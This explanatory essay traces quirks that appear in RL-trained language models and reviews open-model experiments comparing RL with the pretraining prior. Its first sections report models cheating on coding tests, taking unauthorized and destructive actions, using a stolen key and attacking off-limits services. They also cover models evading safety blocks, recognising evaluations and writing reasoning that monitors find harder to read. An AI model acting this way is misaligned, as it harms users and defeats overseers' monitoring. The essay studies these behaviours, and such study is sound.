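When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65 percent less likely than Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier, to use shortcuts or loopholes on agentic tasks that invite them. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, still cheated on 45 percent of the coding tasks in one of Anthropic's tests when the prompt did not warn against it. Anthropic's retraining had therefore not removed the tendency, and the wording of the prompt still mattered. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that cheating increased again.

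Later Claude models have improved at avoiding unsafe actions when they operate a computer, a separate problem from special-casing. On a benchmark that OpenAI built and ran, the failure rate was 18.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 9.5 percent for Fable 5.1.

Google never explained its August 2025 updates to address Gemini's self-insults, and evidence about later Gemini models is mostly anecdotal. In the AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro seemed more suspicious than self-critical, so the trait may have faded or taken another form. A model can also still be capable of behavior it rarely shows. The repaired Gemma rarely began an outburst but would still continue one that had already started.

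### From GPT-5.6's cheating to GPT-6

Of the quirks, cheating most clearly failed to fade. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found reward hacking in about 1 percent of all attempts in early tests of o3. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

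The cheating kept METR from measuring how capable Sol was. METR estimates how long a task, timed by how long it takes a human, a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR cautions that prompts and task instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

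OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a related problem: GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though this was still rare. In one simulated case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others, killed the processes running on them and later acknowledged that someone's work might have been lost.

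OpenAI had also changed how it kept models from overwriting users' files. Earlier models had relied partly on an extra-cautious prompt, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without it. GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites (0.83 against 0.88).

Astra followed eight weeks after that system card, and in OpenAI's tests it behaved far better than Sol:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
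|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or evaded a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row covers 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. Sol received 73 serious flags on these tasks and Astra received 34. OpenAI says it changed the whole training process for Astra, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during RL, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on many kinds of task. It built the tests behind the second and third rows after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. This suggests that the new process changed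 Astra's behavior more broadly than suppressing a few known symptoms would have.

In the office test, most of Astra's improvement over Sol was in the network itself and did not depend on a prompt. OpenAI's products come with instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Without these instructions, Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes was 3.4 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for Sol. Adding them cut Astra's rate only to 3.0 percent but Sol's to 8.0 percent, so prompting could fix most of Sol's problem.

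Some overreach remained. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra for the kind of attack that Claude Mythos 5 had made on a stranger's software project. In simulated hacking challenges whose instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500.

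### What the repairs changed

| Quirk | Repair | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about work (o3) | Reward for admitting failure, plus a prompt in products | Fell in GPT-5, returned in a new form in GPT-5.1, fell again in GPT-5.2 |
| Odd vocabulary (o3) | None announced | Apparently faded |
| Mixed languages (GPT-5.3-Codex) | None announced | Later rate unknown |
| Goblins (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) | Prompt for GPT-5.5, then reward and dataset | Later rate unknown |
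| Special-casing (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Retraining | Fell in Claude 4, still common in Opus 4.6 without a warning |
| Self-insults (Gemini 2.5) | Unspecified updates | May have changed form |
| Cheating and unauthorized actions (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Datasets and rewards, plus a prompt | Fell sharply in Astra, though credential searches rose |

The speed of the successful repairs counts against the view that RL makes these quirks unavoidable. OpenAI more than halved o3's rate of deception in four months and moved from Sol to Astra in even less time. Both new models were also more capable than the ones they replaced.

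Some quirks returned, which is some evidence that RL keeps pushing models in the same direction and developers have to keep correcting for it, as a defender of prior erosion could argue. But the quirks returned less steadily than you would expect if the pressure were constant, and OpenAI traced the largest relapse to a single bug.

A more serious doubt is whether the lower rates are real. OpenAI measured several of them by having another model read the chain of thought, which works only if the chain of thought reveals the misconduct. For the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that this monitor caught 84 percent of deceptive responses. If it caught that share of o3's but only about 37 percent of GPT-5's, the measured fall from 4.8 to 2.1 percent would reflect no real change. That is unlikely, because GPT-5 also invented far fewer answers about missing images, which can be checked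 without reading the chain of thought.

The same doubt is harder to dismiss for Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence of misconduct than Sol's. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organization. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch serious misconduct by Astra, that alone would explain the drop from 73 flags to 34. The tests of what Astra did, such as whether it attacked the off-limits service, are better evidence.

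Astra may also have behaved well because it recognized the tests. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* raises this problem about Sol, which mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

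Astra's control over its own reasoning text did grow during RL, and this trait is nearly the opposite of o3's odd vocabulary. OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. OpenAI is still investigating the cause and is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward the reasoning text directly. A model with this much control can reason in ordinary English when asked, but that English may have less to do with how it reaches its answers.

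Astra can also do part of its reasoning inside the network, without writing it down. When told to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly identified a historical official. That may have needed only memory, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes harder tests with written reasoning turned off. The paper puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, although the test suite was nearly too easy to give a firm figure. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's written reasoning is correspondingly shorter than Sol's and more often empty. When GPT-5.1 stopped using words like "marinade", that was some evidence that its reasoning had become more ordinary. The absence of such words from Astra's chain of thought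 is weaker evidence, because Astra no longer writes out some of the steps where they might have appeared.

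## What do controlled experiments on openly released models show?

OpenAI changed so much between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that nobody outside the company can tell which change made Astra behave better. Open models remove much of this difficulty because anyone can download the base model, train it with a reward they choose, save copies along the way, and repeat the run with one thing changed. Researchers have done this many times since early 2025, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's Olmo.

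Most of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and they probably received less RL than commercial models do. The researchers usually wanted to explain gains in mathematics rather than odd habits. Their results are still relevant to those habits because, if RL erodes the pretraining prior, a model should move measurably away from its base as RL continues.

### How far does RL move a model?

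Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under RL and SFT. They trained many copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. The RL rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. As the RL copies got better at the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT copies reached similar skill only by getting worse on the benchmarks.

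A toy version of the experiment suggests why. A small network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 2. RL reinforces whichever correct label the network already tends to give, while SFT makes the network copy the labels in the examples, so it may have to replace one correct answer with another. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well here (R² = 0.96) and fairly well in the language models (0.71). When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. So forgetting depends on how far the training examples are from what the model would have written anyway.

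*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under RL. However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which would account for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore useful as a warning sign, but finding out what a model has lost still requires testing it.

RL also leaves most of a network's weights nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had far more RL than most open models, the figure was 86 percent. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged.

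This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the changed weights were spread through nearly every part of the network, and a small share of a very large model is still many weights. The share of changed weights is also a poor guide to how differently a model writes.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) took solutions written by two RL-trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the probabilities that the base and RL models gave to each next token. For the version trained with SimpleRL, a cautious RL recipe, the probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98 percent of positions. For the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, the figure was still above 83 percent. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

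The team had one model write a solution and swapped in the other model's choice at some of the positions where the two disagreed. These few changes accounted for nearly all the difference in accuracy.

| Model writing most of the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Share swapped | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | Rose from 8% to over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | Fell from 26% to about 8% |
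| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | Rose from 8% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | Fell from 45% to about 8% |

A Qwen model trained with RL still mostly produces tokens that the base model ranked highly. At the positions that RL changed most, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 percent with SimpleRL.

Such small changes could still produce something like o3's vocabulary. A model that wrote "marinade" once in every 1,200 words would use it in fewer than 0.1 percent of positions, so the two models could agree at 98 percent of positions and readers would still find the chain of thought bizarre. The evidence about the base model's top three tokens is more relevant, because "marinade" would rarely be among the most likely words in a chemistry solution. The RL in these experiments mostly did not promote words that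 the base model ranked so low.

### Which stage costs the most variety?

The Allen Institute released three lines of Olmo 3 models built on the same base. Think was trained with SFT on chains of thought, then preference training, then RL. Instruct went through similar stages with broader data, and RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 of these models answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

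| Line | Change at SFT | Change at preference training | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, when it learned to imitate chains of thought from two teacher models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Someone who compared only the finished model with its base might have blamed RL for that loss. Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, though, so their results don't show whether the reasoning itself became more uniform.

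One result does point toward erosion. The Allen Institute released many intermediate copies of the RL-Zero model trained on code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed one run of this model for 2,400 steps, testing how well it recalled information from the prompt. When the model had ten items to keep track of, recall fell from 59 to 51 percent. A separate probe of the network's internal activity found no clear decline, so the model may have kept the information but become worse at using it. Erosion of the prior predicts this kind of slow loss during RL on an unrelated task, but this is a single run, and it tested recall from a prompt rather than knowledge of human text.

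### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

If RL only makes a model choose more often among things it could already write, then its quirks should also come from what the base model could write. Researchers have tested the corresponding claim about skills with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

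1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After RL it solves A in 90 percent of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt the RL model looks far better. With 256 attempts it looks worse, because the base model eventually solves both problems.

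*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version. In one of the team's own training runs, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

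A model given enough attempts can guess a correct answer, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and it had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The RL model had valid solutions for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's performance.

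The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to each model's solutions. It was as high for the RL model's solutions as for the more typical of the base model's own. This is close to a direct test for erosion of the prior, since text from a model that had moved far from its base should have low probability under that base. But the check covered only two competition problems, with 16 solutions to each from the RL model.

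*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding but got right after RL. The model before RL could already solve all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. Most of the benefit of short RL came from more reliable formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

### Can longer RL go beyond the base model?

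Defenders of RL reply that such training runs are too short or too simple to teach anything new. The ProRL study argued that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that its base model cannot, even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested the idea in an artificial language, where they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining.

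The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In RL it had to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the output format and the final letter. For many problems, the ordinary route took more than 256 tokens. The base model solved 14 of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

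It did so by inventing shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. These steps are valid but never appeared in pretraining. They began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the ordinary steps by about round 12,500. A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on problems about simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before.

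This is the best evidence that RL can create ways of working that a base model almost never shows. The shortcuts also resemble the useful shorthand that o3 may have developed. They arose late, under pressure to be brief, and would puzzle someone who knew only the original rules. But pretraining supplied the pieces they were made from, and the team found that how pretraining organized those pieces affected which shortcuts emerged. The shortcuts also had a definite meaning, which nobody has found for "marinade".

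Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model trained by imitation picked up many more invalid steps. A successful attempt can contain a useless step, and imitation trains the model to reproduce the whole attempt. RL also trains on failed attempts, so it discourages a step that appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. This result would fit the suggestion that o3 picked up more filler repetition by imitating its own outputs.

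Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. RL has no success to reinforce on problems a model never solves, so the team located the problems at the edge of each model's ability and had the model imitate a teacher's solutions to a few of them before each of three rounds of RL. Pass@256 then rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. Because the new ideas came from the teacher, this result is better evidence of how to give RL something to reinforce than of what RL can discover alone.

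Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right about the short runs they studied, but their conclusion does not extend to RL in general. A human-like quirk in a lightly trained model most likely began as something the base model occasionally wrote. A model with as much RL as o3 could plausibly have developed habits that its base model never had.

### How did "Okay" become a reasoning habit?

The clearest experiment on where a habit comes from changed the first words of a solution. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed that correct answers from the Olmo 3 base model tended to open differently from incorrect ones. When they started the answer with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay" and let the base model continue, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42 to 78 percent. A version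 trained with RL scored 75 percent. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent.

Over 300 steps of RL, the probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 14 to 65 percent in Olmo, and that of "Alright," rose from 4 to 58 percent in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and RL models gave similar probabilities to whatever came next. Much of RL's effect in these runs was to change how responses began.

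Because the reward was for correct answers only, the formula for RL with a KL penalty would suggest a smaller increase. If RL had kept Qwen's correct solutions in their original proportions, "Alright," would have risen from 4 percent to about 5 percent (0.04 × 0.87/0.72). Repeated updates probably account for the rest of the increase, because each one starts from the higher rate the last one produced.

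Olmo 3 learned to open with "Okay" in midtraining, where 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples begin that way. To test whether the association between this word and reasoning mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the midtraining from the same starting point. They made each model open with "Chicken". The model trained on the original data scored 2.4 percent, and on one algebra problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2 percent, almost the same as when it opened with "Okay" (38.3 percent). In other contexts it still used "chicken" for a bird or food.

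RL on the edited model would presumably make "Chicken" its usual opening. Someone who read the transcripts without knowing about the edit could mistake the word for part of a private language that developed during RL. RL would have made the word frequent, but midtraining would have given it its effect on the reasoning, and neither would show that the model had lost its grasp of English. Nobody has shown that "marinade" has a similar history, but the experiment shows why a strange word in a chain of thought is poor evidence of which stage of training it came from.

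The result has limits. Wang and colleagues studied RL applied to base models without SFT first, and they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Olmo's midtraining data may also make the effect unusually strong, because so many of its examples open the same way.

### Why do random rewards help some models?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models.

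The Qwen model's habit of writing Python code that it could not run grew along with its scores. It wrote such code in 65 percent of its solutions before RL and in over 90 percent after RL with uninformative rewards. RL therefore made an existing habit more frequent even though the reward did not favor it. The habit is similar to o3's imaginary code runs, but milder.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent either way, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, since no probability exceeds 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping can therefore block decreases in such a token's probability but not increases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so tokens that were already likely become more likely on balance.

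Others dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations and leaves the question open. One is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on a newer competition. The other explanation is that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers rewarded by chance are wrong.

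An experiment with Olmo 2 makes it unlikely that the quality of the answers is the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one copy of the model from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

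| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Copy from early midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Only the model being trained differed within each row, so the difference in results comes from what that model had already learned. Individual runs also varied widely. The midtrained copy started at 13.5 percent accuracy and gained little on average from the first set of answers, but one run ended at 80 percent. Identical models trained with the same kind of reward can turn out very differently by chance, so a quirk that appears in a single training run may be weak evidence about RL.

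The base model matters with correct rewards too. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a Llama model of the same size. The Qwen model already tended to check its work and go back after mistakes, and RL improved it dramatically. The Llama model rarely did either, even during training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that a base model's pass@k generally predicts how well it will do after RL. The gap between models can change, however. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work in which extra pretraining on examples of useful reasoning behaviors let a model that had stalled under RL go on improving.

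These results complicate the reward-artifact explanation. Code-writing spread in Qwen under rewards that contained no preference at all. OpenAI searched the rewards for the cause of the goblins, but the same search would find nothing for a quirk of this kind. The identifiable cause would be the data that made the habit common before RL.

### What is new inside the network?

Researchers can also look for erosion by comparing the concepts that a network represents before and after training. A crosscoder learns one shared list of concepts for two networks and shows which of them appear in only one. Early results suggested that chat training created many concepts that the base model lacked. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the way the crosscoder was trained had exaggerated the number, because it labeled some concepts as new when both networks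 had them. A corrected version still found some concepts specific to the chat model, including false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. An assistant has to deal with these things, so they fit the idea that later training adds to a character better than the idea that it replaces one. But the comparison covers only chat training, and a heavily trained reasoning model could look different.

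Characters learned in pretraining also remain available for some time afterward. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, like the Assistant axis. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took such vectors from copies of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining and added them to the SFT version of the Instruct model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no significant effect, but the vector from 2.97 trillion tokens raised the trait's score by 8.5 points and the one from 5.93 trillion by 13. So the SFT model still represented the trait in roughly the same way as the base model, though the test did not cover models after RL.

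*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) is one of the few studies to track a trait-like measure through the later stages of training. It gave Olmo 3 models choices between gambles and estimated their risk attitudes after SFT, preference training and RL. Neither preference training nor RL changed the estimates systematically.

Most of the other experiments measure skill, variety or distance from the base model. They seldom measure vocabulary or character, which are what people noticed in o3, Gemini and Claude. Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama's word frequencies is an exception, but it did not cover chains of thought. A model could develop a private vocabulary or an irritable tone while all its test scores and most of its next-token probabilities stayed the same.

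### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start from one open base model and vary three things separately, which are the reward, the KL penalty and the amount of RL. Four rewards would be enough:

- correct answers only
- correct answers plus a reward model trained on human preferences, which sees only the final answer
- correct answers plus a small bonus for one harmless style, as a deliberately planted artifact
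- random rewards

The researchers would test each of the four rewards with no KL penalty, a weak one and a strong one, always measured against the original base model. With five random seeds for each combination, that makes 60 runs. Comparing different amounts of RL needs no extra runs, because the researchers can save copies of the model after, say, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps. Long training matters because the shortcuts in the artificial language appeared only after thousands of rounds.

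The most direct test of erosion is how well each copy still predicts human text. The researchers would need text from before ChatGPT that the model has not seen, including forum posts and novels as well as mathematics. A model's average penalty per token on such text is

average of −log π = H + KL(human text ‖ π)

where π is the model's probability for each token and H is the unpredictability of the text itself. H is the same for every copy, so any rise in the penalty is a rise in the distance from human text. If the average goes from 2.00 to 2.10, the model has moved 0.10 further away per token, even though nobody knows H.

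The penalty could rise even if the model has kept its knowledge of human writing. After RL on mathematics, a model may predict a forum post badly because it assigns too much probability to worked solutions in every kind of text. The researchers could check this by briefly training each copy on human text. If the penalty returns to its old level almost at once, RL probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

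Researchers should count words separately in the reasoning and in the answers, and compare both counts with the base model's solutions to the same problems. The well-known counts for o3 use web text as the comparison, which mixes the effect of RL with the effect of the subject matter. With an open model, researchers could also run the deletion test that outsiders could not run on o3.

To measure character, researchers could use persona vectors along with behavioral tests, such as rejecting every answer the model gives, as in the Gemma experiments, or asking the model how it obtained a number. They should mainly check whether related traits change together.

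| Result to look for | Prior erosion | Reward artifact | Persona-shaped trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of human text | Gets worse with more RL under every informative reward | Little change outside the rewarded style | Little change |
| Odd words | Increase under every informative reward | Increase under one reward or after one kind of data | Suit a recognizable kind of writer |
| Different seeds, same reward | All become stranger, in different ways | The same quirk each time | The same group of traits each time |
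| Different rewards at the same KL distance | Similarly strange | Different quirks | Different quirks if the rewards favor different characters |
| Persona traits | Become weaker or less coherent | Unrelated traits stay the same | Related traits change together |

The row on equal KL distance would be the most informative, because it compares copies of a model that have moved equally far from the base under different rewards. If the copies are equally strange, distance is what matters, but if each has its own quirk, the reward matters more. Simply adding a KL penalty would not settle much, because a penalty that works should reduce every kind of quirk. The penalty may not even keep the model as varied as its base. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@128 was much lower than without it.

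Another possible outcome is that each seed develops its own odd words while prediction of human text stays the same. None of the three explanations predicts this in its strong form, and it would suggest that mannerisms spread by accident.

The researchers could use the method of the "chicken" experiment to find out where a quirk's form comes from. They could rewrite the reasoning examples in midtraining so that the writer sounds anxious in one version and calm in another, keep the mathematics the same, and then apply identical RL to a model trained on each. If both models make the same mistakes but only one produces harsh self-criticism, the form came from the data. If both end up with the same unfamiliar style, RL is the better explanation.

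### How much of this does Olmo 3 already allow?

Part of the experiment needs no new training. The RL-Zero line includes separate models for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture, and two further models that had more RL on mathematics and code. Researchers could compare all of them with the same base model. The code model has many saved steps, so researchers could also plot its word frequencies and how well it predicts human text against the amount of RL. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used a 32-billion-parameter Think model given extended RL. It found that the model's explanations of its own behavior helped people or programs predict that behavior most at this last stage. If RL were steadily making the model's language less meaningful, one would expect the explanations to become less helpful.

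The release does not cover the remaining experiments. Olmo 3's RL had no KL penalty, so there is no penalized model to compare it with. The RL-Zero models differ in their training problems as well as their rewards, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the reward. A fair comparison would also need several seeds for each. Someone would have to run the experiments on the preference reward, the planted style and the random rewards from scratch.

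Olmo 3's base model was also trained on some text that humans didn't write, since its midtraining included reasoning by QwQ and Gemini. The researchers could avoid this by starting RL from a copy saved before midtraining. Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards could already improve Olmo 2 late in pretraining, so this should work, though the model would probably learn more slowly. Scale is a harder problem, because even if a 7-billion-parameter model still predicted human text well after 10,000 steps, a company's largest model might lose some of that ability after far more RL on much longer tasks.
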